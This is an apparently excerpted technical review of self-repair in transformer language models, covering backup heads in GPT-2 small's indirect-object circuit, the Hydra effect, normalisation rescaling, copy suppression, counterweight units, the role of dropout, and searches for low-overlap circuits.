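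A proper experiment would train models with the same architecture, data and starting weights at several dropout rates, including zero, and repeat the training several times at each rate. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training, notes that most circuit analyses study a single model, often at a single checkpoint, so it is unclear whether the same circuits would appear in another run. Because dropout makes language models worse, researchers should compare the models both after equal amounts of training and at equal loss. They should also include a condition that drops whole attention heads, which makes backups more useful during training.

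The main outcome would be the share of each head's direct effect that later components restore:

self-repair = 1 − (fall in the logit after ablation) / (direct effect)

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary training text. The self-repair varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the lost effect. The experiment would therefore need to use many prompts and average over heads with a clear direct effect.

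An average alone would not distinguish backups from counterweights. The researchers could find backups by ablating the main heads and looking for others that become important, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. When given the main name-copying heads, their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablations. The researchers could identify counterweights by removing a signal gradually. Ahmad and colleagues found that counterweights respond in proportion to the change in the signal, whereas a dormant backup should respond little until much of the signal is gone.

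If dropout causes backups, the number of backups should rise with the dropout rate, especially when training drops whole heads. If self-repair is mainly a by-product of counterweights and normalisation, models trained with and without dropout should show similar amounts of it. Both could be true, with dropout adding backups to self-repair that would exist anyway.

The experiment is feasible with models the size of GPT-2 small, but they need enough training to learn the behaviour under study. When Elimadi trained a model of this kind from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens, it chose the correct name on only 55.4% of IOI prompts, close to chance. Measuring self-repair on ordinary text would avoid this problem. The Pythia models from the editing experiments already vary in dropout rate, so a first test could ablate their heads and would take little compute.

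## Self-repair after ablation in language models

Researchers first noticed self-repair in 2022, while working out how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. Later studies found it in larger models, in models trained without dropout, and on ordinary text. These studies also changed how researchers interpret the original discovery.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues generated their test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. One sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. The model gave the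 right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

A simple rule solves the task: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that carry out roughly these steps:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before. Duplicate token heads do this by attending to the first "John". Induction heads do it indirectly. An earlier head marks "went" as the word that follows "John", and the induction heads attend to "went" because of this mark.
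2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this information from the second "John". Their output makes the next group of heads attend less to both occurrences of the name.
3. Also at "to", three name mover heads attend mostly to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching, working backwards from the output. Path patching replaces a head's output with the same head's output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths through the network. They first patched the paths that lead straight to the logits, which revealed the three name movers. They then patched the paths into the name movers, which revealed the S-inhibition heads, and continued in this way back to the start of the circuit. They also found two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name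 they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

Further tests supported the account. The researchers calculated what each name mover would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also tested sentences that repeated both names, which should confuse the model if it relies on finding the repeated name. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

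The circuit covers only attention heads, although the MLPs are also necessary. Ablating any one MLP after the first layer left the model able to do the task, but ablating all of them together made it fail. Single ablations alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the later MLPs were irrelevant.

### The backup heads

Most kinds of head in the circuit had several members, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated all three known name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18, although they had expected the model to fail. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found that other heads now had a direct effect on the output. They selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers.

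The eight backup heads were already doing various things in the intact model. Four of the eight behaved much like the name movers they were supposed to replace. Two attended equally to both names and copied both. One mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses, which in this sentence means the second "John". This fits the later finding that the backup heads copy names in other kinds of text.

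The backups were only part of the reason the drop was so small. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative name movers. Once the name movers are gone, these heads attend less to the correct name and so lower its logit less. Ahmad and colleagues have since extended this kind of explanation to self-repair in general.

The backups would have been easy to miss if faithfulness had been the only test. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one that left out the backups and the negative name movers. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. But when the researchers removed the same group of heads from both the model and the smaller circuit, the model performed much better than the circuit, which revealed the omission.

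Even the 26-head circuit was incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the model and the circuit as differently as possible. The worst set they found left a gap of 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. GPT-2 small therefore has ways of doing the task beyond the eight listed backups.

### Why researchers suspected dropout

Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that dropout caused the backups fits GPT-2's training settings. The GPT-2 configuration in MindNLP, a third-party software library, sets dropout at 10% for the vectors that represent the input tokens, the outputs that layers add to the residual stream, and the attention weights, which determine how much a head takes from each position in the text.

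Dropout on attention weights makes the hypothesis somewhat plausible, because a name mover takes the name mostly from one position. If dropout sets the weight on that position to zero, the head loses the name. At a rate of 10%, at least one of three name movers loses it 27% of the time, and all three lose it 0.1% of the time. Training could therefore favour a later head that supplies the name when an earlier one fails. But the same pressure would also favour having several name movers, and either effect may have been too weak to shape GPT-2.

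In a reply collected in *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, Neel Nanda agreed that backup heads should intuitively come from dropout, so he was surprised by the signs of them in GPT-Neo.

### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found stronger evidence against this explanation in a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, whose training they knew in detail. They used 1,209 prompts that the model could complete correctly only by knowing a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball".

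"The Hydra Effect" measured the direct and total effects of every attention and MLP layer on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest. For the direct effect, it converted each layer's output alone into logits, with the final normalisation fixed at its value from the intact run. For the total effect, it used resample ablation with 15 alternative prompts, because single replacements gave noisy results.

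The two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

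McGrath and colleagues added up these changes to get the total compensation:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before ablation)

where the sum covers all the attention and MLP layers that come after the ablated one. Suppose that the ablated layer contributed 2 to the logit. In response, a later attention layer raises its contribution from 0.3 to 1.1, and a later MLP goes from −1.0 to −0.4. The compensation is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2. Only the attention layer's 0.8 is a Hydra effect, while the MLP's 0.6 comes from weaker opposition.

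Later layers compensated most for ablations in the middle layers, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Early layers had almost no direct effect to restore, because they influence the answer mainly by supplying information to later layers. The last layers had few layers after them to compensate. For every attention layer after the thirteenth, compensation was incomplete on average.

The relationship was strongest at layer 23, where the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. This percentage measures how predictable the compensation was, so it would be 100% if later layers always restored exactly 70% of the loss.

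The 70% figure combines the Hydra effect with the weakened opposition from MLPs, in proportions that change with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, attention layers contributed considerably more to the response. At layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs, so although it was the most predictable in the study, it is poor evidence that one attention layer compensates for the loss of another. The examples involving layer 20 and the ablations of earlier layers are better evidence.

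DeepMind had trained the model without any form of dropout, including methods that skip whole layers at random. McGrath and colleagues concluded that they had disproved the dropout hypothesis, but GPT-2's backup heads could still have come from dropout. The experiments also differed, since the GPT-2 study removed three heads from a small model that was choosing between two names, while McGrath and colleagues removed entire layers from a much larger model that was recalling facts.

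### Single heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues left open how common self-repair is outside factual prompts, and whether it occurs when less than a whole layer is removed. Rushing and Nanda studied both questions in 2024. They ablated individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on one million tokens of its training data. They compared each head's direct effect on the correct next token with the total effect of resample ablating that head.

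For many heads, ablation lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect. Most heads contribute noticeably to only a few predictions, so an average over all tokens gives little information about a head's main role. Rushing and Nanda therefore also examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. On these tokens, they found self-repair for many heads in later layers in all seven models they tested, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families.

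Even some attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In this model, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads and could have responded to their removal.

The repair was usually partial. It also varied so much that Rushing and Nanda rejected simple summaries, such as the idea that later components restore 70% of the effect of every late head. They plotted results for four heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens. Two showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Another head often had a large direct effect, but the change in the logit after ablation was not clearly related to that effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may repair the loss of that head almost fully.

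On some tokens, self-repair more than made up for the ablated head's contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it raises that logit by 0.1, the self-repair is 0.6. The model predicts better without the head, even though the head directly supported the right answer. A backup that only replaced the missing signal would not raise the logit.

The variation also makes it hard to state how much self-repair a model has. A head with a direct effect of 0.01 and self-repair of 0.2 has a repair rate of 2,000%, and a few such cases can dominate an average. Restricting the analysis to tokens with large direct effects reduces this problem, but the result describes only those tokens. It is not directly comparable with McGrath and colleagues' 70%, which describes whole layers on factual prompts.

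Rushing and Nanda observed informally that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. They suggest that a model may dedicate particular heads to these basic operations because it needs them on nearly all text. However, *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* reports that the heads that compensated for one another in that model had the attention pattern of induction heads. Neither observation is systematic enough to settle the matter. Rushing and Nanda's method also measures only the repair of direct effects, so it could miss one head taking over another's job of supplying information to later layers.

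### Dropout in the models tested

Three of the models in Rushing and Nanda's study provide further evidence about dropout. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced these models, lists their dropout as zero for both attention and hidden layers. The table gives the dropout settings for all the models in which researchers have reported self-repair or similar compensation in the studies described here.

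| Model | Parts ablated | Dropout in training | Basis for the dropout setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Heads | 10% | MindNLP's copy of the configuration |
| GPT-2 medium and large | Heads | 10% | MindNLP's copy of the configuration |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | Attention and MLP layers | None | McGrath and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B | Heads | None | *Pythia* |
| Llama-7B | Heads | Unconfirmed | – |
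| GPT-Neo | Heads | Probably none | A participant's memory in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* |

The Chinchilla and Pythia results show that self-repair can occur without dropout. They come from two research teams and two model families, and cover ablations of both whole layers and single heads.

It is less certain that backup heads like those in GPT-2 small can develop without dropout. Rushing and Nanda's measurements in Pythia combine every kind of response, including normalisation and later MLPs counteracting less. The Hydra effect in Chinchilla is closer to a backup, because one attention layer increases its contribution when another is ablated. But McGrath and colleagues did not break the response down into individual heads, and left open whether the same heads compensate across different prompts.

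The table also can't show whether dropout increases self-repair, because GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on different text and have different layer layouts. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP reads the output of that layer's attention heads, so it can respond when a researcher ablates one of them. In Pythia, the MLP and the heads work in parallel, so only later layers can respond. GPT-2 might therefore show more self-repair than Pythia even if dropout had no effect, and if it showed less, dropout could still have had an effect.

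Training is noisy even without dropout, because gradient descent normally calculates each update from a small random sample of the data. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these noisy updates might occasionally break a component, acting as a kind of "natural dropout". A network that could withstand such failures would do better during training, even though its components never fail in use. They describe this idea as conjecture. Testing it would require varying the noise in the updates and measuring how self-repair changes, which can't be done by ablating finished models.

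Besides the Pythia models from the fact-editing experiments, two variants of Pythia-160M that the research group EleutherAI has released could allow a closer comparison for ordinary dropout. Their names, *pythia-160m-alldropout* and *pythia-160m-attndropout*, indicate that one uses dropout throughout the model and the other only in attention. They would be suitable if their training otherwise matched that of the standard model.

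## What causes self-repair

Dropout can't explain self-repair in models trained without it, so researchers have looked for causes in how intact networks work. They have found several, and more than one can contribute after the same ablation. It matters whether each mechanism keeps the output correct when a component fails, and whether training favoured the mechanism for that reason.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

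The final normalisation step, called LayerNorm in GPT-2 and Pythia, divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If an ablation shortens the stream, S falls to a smaller value S′, and the contributions of all the remaining components grow. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head in the last layer of a model such as Pythia, where only the normalisation can respond:

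change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and ablating the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale therefore repairs 38% of the direct effect. The repair is this large because the rescaling acts on the whole logit, of which the head supplied only a twentieth.

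An ablation tends to shorten the stream because a head's output usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when many components predict the same token, while the replacement output does not. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The stream was shorter after ablation (S/S′ above 1) on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

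To estimate how much rescaling matters, Rushing and Nanda divided the repair it caused on each token by the head's direct effect, counting anything below 0% as 0% and above 100% as 100%. The average was around 30% in many layers of most models. These cut-offs make the figure hard to interpret, because the average would also be 30% if rescaling more than replaced the direct effect on three tokens out of ten and made things worse on the other seven. The figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper's summary presents it as a share of self-repair. They treat it as a rough indication that the mechanism matters.

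Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks highest. It isn't fault tolerance, because it makes the model more confident in the token that already ranks highest, whether that prediction is right or wrong.

### Neurons that erase earlier outputs

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers partly cancel what earlier components write, and cancel less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced this erasure to single neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that repaired the most had been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole had almost always been raising that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the erasure.

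A few neurons do much of the repair. In one Llama-7B layer of 11,008 neurons, the neuron that repaired the most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Roughly 40% of the layer's neurons also changed a little, but these changes largely cancelled out.

The neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of tokens. A researcher therefore can't find one fixed set of erasure neurons and ablate it along with the head.

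An erasure neuron compensates for a missing signal by subtracting less, not by supplying the signal itself. Rushing and Nanda did not establish why training produces such neurons, but there is a better-understood example among attention heads.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* explains what one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers does on ordinary text. This is head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. To test this description, the researchers ablated everything the head does except attend to predicted words and suppress them. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

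In the IOI task, removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", which leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress.

Nobody knows why training produces copy suppression, but *Copy Suppression* offers three possible reasons. The heads responsible might restrain overconfident predictions, correct earlier heads that copy words too readily, or compensate for a side effect of using the same matrix to read tokens in and to compute logits. Head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so. The Pythia models were trained without dropout and with separate matrices, but they also have a weaker form of copy suppression, so neither dropout nor a shared matrix is necessary for it. All three reasons concern the predictions of an intact model, so none requires components to fail during training.

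Copy suppression can also make one head look like a backup for another. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, suppresses whatever prediction remains after head 10.7 has acted. Ablating head 10.7 leaves a stronger prediction, so head 11.10 suppresses it more, partly making up for the loss of head 10.7. This happens only because head 11.10 responds to the same signal one layer later.

Copy suppression doesn't explain GPT-2 small's backup name movers. A negative head attends more to a name when the name movers predict it, whereas a backup attends less. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend to the name and copy it. In another test, removing only the direction that raises the name's logit from the name movers' output to the backups hardly changed most of them, so the signal that suppresses their attention to the name must lie mainly in the rest of that output.

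### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda suggest that backups are less surprising if each layer takes in a draft of the final prediction and tends to improve it. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads in different layers might then be able to do the same job. The earliest would do it and produce a signal that keeps the others inactive. If a researcher ablated that head, the signal would be missing and a later head would do the job.

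Some direct evidence supports this hypothesis. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. Rushing and Nanda also tried adding a head's own output back into its input. Some heads then contributed less, and one in GPT-2 medium did so in proportion to the amount added, as the hypothesis predicts. Other heads contributed more, which it doesn't predict. Some jobs may also be too complex to repeat in a later layer. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, for example, depend on several earlier steps.

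Iterative inference would provide real fault tolerance, because a later head would take over the function of a lost one. But training could produce this tolerance without breaking any components. On ordinary text, an early head does its job well on some inputs and badly on others, so a later head that finishes the job lowers the loss even when every component is intact. The ReLU backup in the earlier dropout example has the same design, since it supplies whatever the first unit did not. It is therefore impossible to tell from the design alone whether noise in training was responsible for it.

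### Treating an ablation as a dose

Most of this evidence compares an intact model with an ablated one. These two measurements can't show whether a component switches on after a loss or responds gradually as a signal weakens, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention.

The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, and the researchers kept the pairs that a model judged correctly. They measured the verdict by its margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("true", "True" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, much of the margin depended on one or two MLP neurons. Giving these core neurons the activations they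 had on the partner statement cut the margin by 53% to 57%.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v then amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

For example, suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m is 2 and Δ is −2. Leaving the neuron at 3 gives a dose of 1. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of 0, which removes the information about whether the statement is true. Setting it to 1 gives a dose of −1, which reverses that information.

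Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 in this example, so it injects twice the opposite signal rather than only removing the neuron's information. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose can be much larger for a pair with a small Δ. Ahmad and colleagues found values as large as 5.1. Resample ablation gives a dose near 1 if the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind, and near −1 if it comes from the opposite kind. Standard ablations therefore apply different doses to different prompts, which might explain part of the variation in self-repair that Rushing and Nanda observed.

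### How later units respond to the dose

Ahmad and colleagues measured 81 units downstream of the core neurons. Most were single neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. They chose units whose weights raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". At each dose they replaced a unit's activation with the value it took on the partner statement, with the core dosed to match, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is the unit's contribution, E, which is positive if the unit supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. E is a total effect, so it includes influence through later components.

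For doses between −1 and 1, the range of the core's natural activations, they found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the unit's response to the core's signal. For one neuron in Mistral's last layer, *own* is about −0.39 and γ about −0.40. This neuron lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core's information is gone, and has almost no effect when that information is reversed. The margin therefore falls by less than the core itself contributes, although this neuron stops opposing the verdict only when the reversal is almost complete.

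Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays may differ in other units, because the researchers selected these by their vocabulary and studied them on only one task.

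They fitted each line to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the unit's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. But a curve through the same three points predicted those measurements more accurately, so the test shows that most units respond smoothly, not that they respond exactly linearly. Beyond a dose of −1 the responses usually levelled off, so the lines don't apply to strong interventions such as the zero ablation in the example.

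Ahmad and colleagues used only the network's weights to measure how closely the direction that a core neuron writes to matches the directions that each later unit reads. Closer matches were also associated with steeper slopes in all four models, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The match doesn't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts the unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the unit's slope.

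Units also changed from opposing the verdict to supporting it in versions of the models not yet trained to follow instructions. Some did so under a learned disturbance unrelated to the swap. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an ablation releases existing opposition and recruits nothing new.

### The dose test on the name-copying heads

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on the IOI circuit, whose components other researchers had chosen. They varied the dose of two name movers in GPT-2 small and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were backup name movers. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next head.

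Two other backups barely responded. The remaining head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled head 10.7. This agrees with the finding that head 11.10 suppresses what head 10.7 leaves behind.

The evidence that a standing response explains the backup heads is weaker than it looks from the count of seven, because a real backup can also have a negative slope. Suppose the correct signal is 1, the core supplies λ, and a backup always supplies the remainder, 1 − λ. This is the same law with *own* = 1 and γ = −1. The backup contributes nothing in the intact model and the full signal at a dose of 0. It meets Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight, but it opposes nothing and is what an engineer would build as a backup.

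The difference is in the contribution to the intact model, *own* + γ. This is negative for most of the 52 counterweights in the true/false task, so those units did oppose the verdict. But for one part of an attention head in Mistral, *own* is 0.30 and γ is −0.08, so it already adds about 0.22 to the margin in the intact model, and adds 0.30 when the core's information is gone.

Standing opposition is also a poor explanation for the backup heads in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* reports that these heads' direct effects were not strongly negative before the ablation. Ablating the name movers stops them from inhibiting the backup heads. The wiring is permanent, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, but the ablation still brings into use heads that were contributing little. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out components that are inactive until an ablation.

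### Separating weaker suppression from backups

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured backup responses and weaker suppression separately in six Pythia models. On IOI prompts, they ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name until about 0.8 of their direct effect on the logit difference was gone, then divided the response into its sources. The table gives averages over 2,000 prompts. A positive response offsets the loss.

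| Model | Direct effect lost | Weaker copy suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
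| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The main source of repair varies between models that were trained on the same data in the same order. In Pythia-410M it was weaker copy suppression, while in the 1B and 1.4B models almost all of it came from other heads. In these three models the preference for the correct name even rose slightly. The three largest models recovered only about a third to a half of the lost preference, and no single source dominated.

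Gupta and colleagues tested what the heads respond to by removing the ablated heads' output from the input of selected later heads, while leaving it in place for every other component. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly changed or contributed slightly less. So losing the direct input from the ablated heads is not enough to activate the backup heads, which must depend on changes elsewhere in the network. This rules out the simplest version of the counterweight account for the backup heads, in which each one responds directly to the lost signal, but a standing connection could still run through other components.

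The backup responses protect the output. When Gupta and colleagues froze the main responding heads at their pre-ablation outputs, the damage from the ablation increased in all six models, by 0.10 to 0.84 logits. Gong and colleagues use the same kind of freezing to check the backups their method identifies.

In Pythia-12B, freezing the responding heads added 0.30 to the damage, even though the net response from other heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel each other out in larger models, but have not tested this. In Pythia-1B, one head provided at least 90% of the positive response from heads, while in Pythia-12B it took 34 heads.

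Because the Pythia models had no dropout, these results strengthen the evidence that heads can compensate for one another without it. The responding heads may not have been dormant, however, since some could be other retrieval heads that were already copying the name.

### Two estimates of the role of normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 30%, because the two measure different things.

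The 4.5% is a share of the change in a single neuron's contribution, for three neurons in three models. Rescaling changes that contribution in proportion to its size, so a factor of 1.02 changes a contribution of −1 by only 0.02. The 30% estimate compares the effect of rescaling on the whole logit with the direct effect of the ablated head. The same factor would change a logit of 10 by 0.2.

The interventions also differ. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with an opposite one, so the residual stream often kept its length or grew longer. Deleting a component tends to shorten the stream, and the researchers state that their limit doesn't apply to deletion. Their highest figure comes from a dose of −7, far outside the natural range, while at −1 normalisation explained no more than 0.6% of the response.

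A third estimate comes from the Pythia models, where normalisation restored between 1% and 15% of the lost direct effect. Gupta and colleagues deleted heads, as in one of Rushing and Nanda's tests, but they measured the difference between two names' logits. Rescaling acts only on that difference, which was about 4 to 5 in the intact models, so it has less to amplify than when a researcher measures one large logit. The share of self-repair that normalisation explains depends on what the researcher removes and which output they measure.

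### Whether a counterweight makes a network fault-tolerant

A counterweight that responds in proportion to a core component gives no more protection against ablation than a weaker core would. Suppose that the core adds 1 to a logit, the counterweight responds by subtracting 0.7, and the rest of the network adds 0.5. The logit is 0.8, and it falls to 0.5 when the core fails. In a network with no counterweight and a core that adds only 0.3, the logit is also 0.8 and also falls to 0.5. The damage in the first network is smaller than the core's direct effect of 1, but this comparison is misleading because both networks lose the same 0.3.

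Suppression can provide real protection if it isn't proportional. For example, several heads might copy the same name, while a later head removes only the part of the prediction above a certain level. If one of the copying heads fails and the rest still exceed that level, the output stays the same. The shape of the response therefore matters for fault tolerance as well as for identifying backups. A straight-line response, which is Ahmad and colleagues' evidence for counterweights, offers no extra protection.

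Even protective suppression could have developed for another reason. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the correct name rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. Gupta and colleagues suggest that copy suppression develops to correct this overshoot. In versions of four models saved at different stages of training, suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together. This is only an association, and the overshoot disappears if the correct name is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of the other name in the sentence.

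The overshoot explanation would also account for the smaller repair in larger models. In the intact models, copy suppression lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 in Pythia-410M and 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so an ablation can release less suppression in the larger model. Overshoot wouldn't explain why other heads respond so much less in the larger models.

Training without dropout never removes a head, so it can't directly reward a response to removal. It can still reward a response to a weak or missing signal, because heads work better on some inputs than on others. A mechanism that developed to handle these ordinary failures would be a form of fault tolerance, even though no one added noise to produce it.

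### Tests that would separate backups from by-products

An evolved backup, which training favoured because it compensates for failures, should differ from a by-product in several ways, and the table lists tests that could distinguish them. Freezing the components that respond to a failure doesn't, because the damage also grows if a component that normally opposes the failed one can't weaken its opposition.

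| Test | Prediction for an evolved backup | Prediction for a by-product | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the main component gradually | The response matches what is missing, or starts only after a large loss | The response is proportional to the change in signal | Mostly gradual, which fits a by-product or a backup that supplies the remainder |
| Remove the responding component from the intact model | Little effect on the task | The output rises if the component was opposing it | Most counterweights in the true/false task opposed the verdict, but GPT-2 small's backups were not strongly opposed to the correct name |
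| Measure the component's value on ordinary text | Little value unless something fails | It lowers the loss with every component intact | Head 10.7 lowers the loss, and GPT-2 small's backups copy names in other text |
| Follow the component through training | It develops after the component it covers for | It develops alongside the behaviour it normally corrects | Copy suppression and overshoot developed together in Pythia, but the equivalent test for backup heads remains to be done |
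| Vary the noise in training | Repair increases when whole components fail more often | Repair stays about the same | The evidence reviewed here compares models that also differ in other ways |

The evidence that self-repair is a by-product is strongest for copy suppression and for most of the counterweights in the true/false task. It is less clear for backup heads, which supply a missing signal but also have other uses in the intact model. A head with other uses could still have been selected for fault tolerance. It might first develop because it copies names in some kinds of text, then become stronger under dropout because it also compensates for missing name movers. Only an experiment that varies the noise could detect this, because the finished head would look much the same either way.

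## Several circuits for one behaviour

Backup heads become visible only after a model is damaged. An intact model might also contain several circuits that can each produce the same behaviour. Exhaustive searches found such circuits in tiny logic-gate networks. For the model to be fault tolerant, the other circuits must also keep it working when one fails.

### Searching for circuits that share little

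Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits with few connections in common. Their method gives every connection between components an adjustable score, which sets the probability of keeping it, and leaves the model's own weights fixed. Dropped connections carry zeros. The search adjusts the scores to minimise four penalties: for wrong answers, for keeping many connections, for leaving a remainder that can still do the task, and for reusing connections from earlier circuits. The last penalty is

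(1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ)

where |E| is the number of connections in the model, lₑ is the score of connection e, σ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, and the sum covers all the connections in earlier circuits.

This search found the two IOI circuits that share 4.1% of their combined connections. They have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total, and 96 in common. On eight other test sets, mostly of grammar, the search found pairs of circuits that shared between 5% and 11% of their combined connections, with each circuit at least 91% accurate.

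Two random sets of the same sizes as the IOI circuits would share about 46 connections. The circuits share twice as many, though Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. In 20 searches for IOI circuits, 11 connections appeared every time, whereas 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have none in common. Those 11 connections alone were enough to produce the correct name on more than 90% of prompts.

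Dropout is not necessary for this kind of variety. Chen and colleagues repeated the 20 searches in Pythia-160M, which was trained without dropout, and only 39 of the 11,470 connections they found appeared in every circuit. However, these circuits were larger than those in GPT-2 small and averaged only 80% accuracy.

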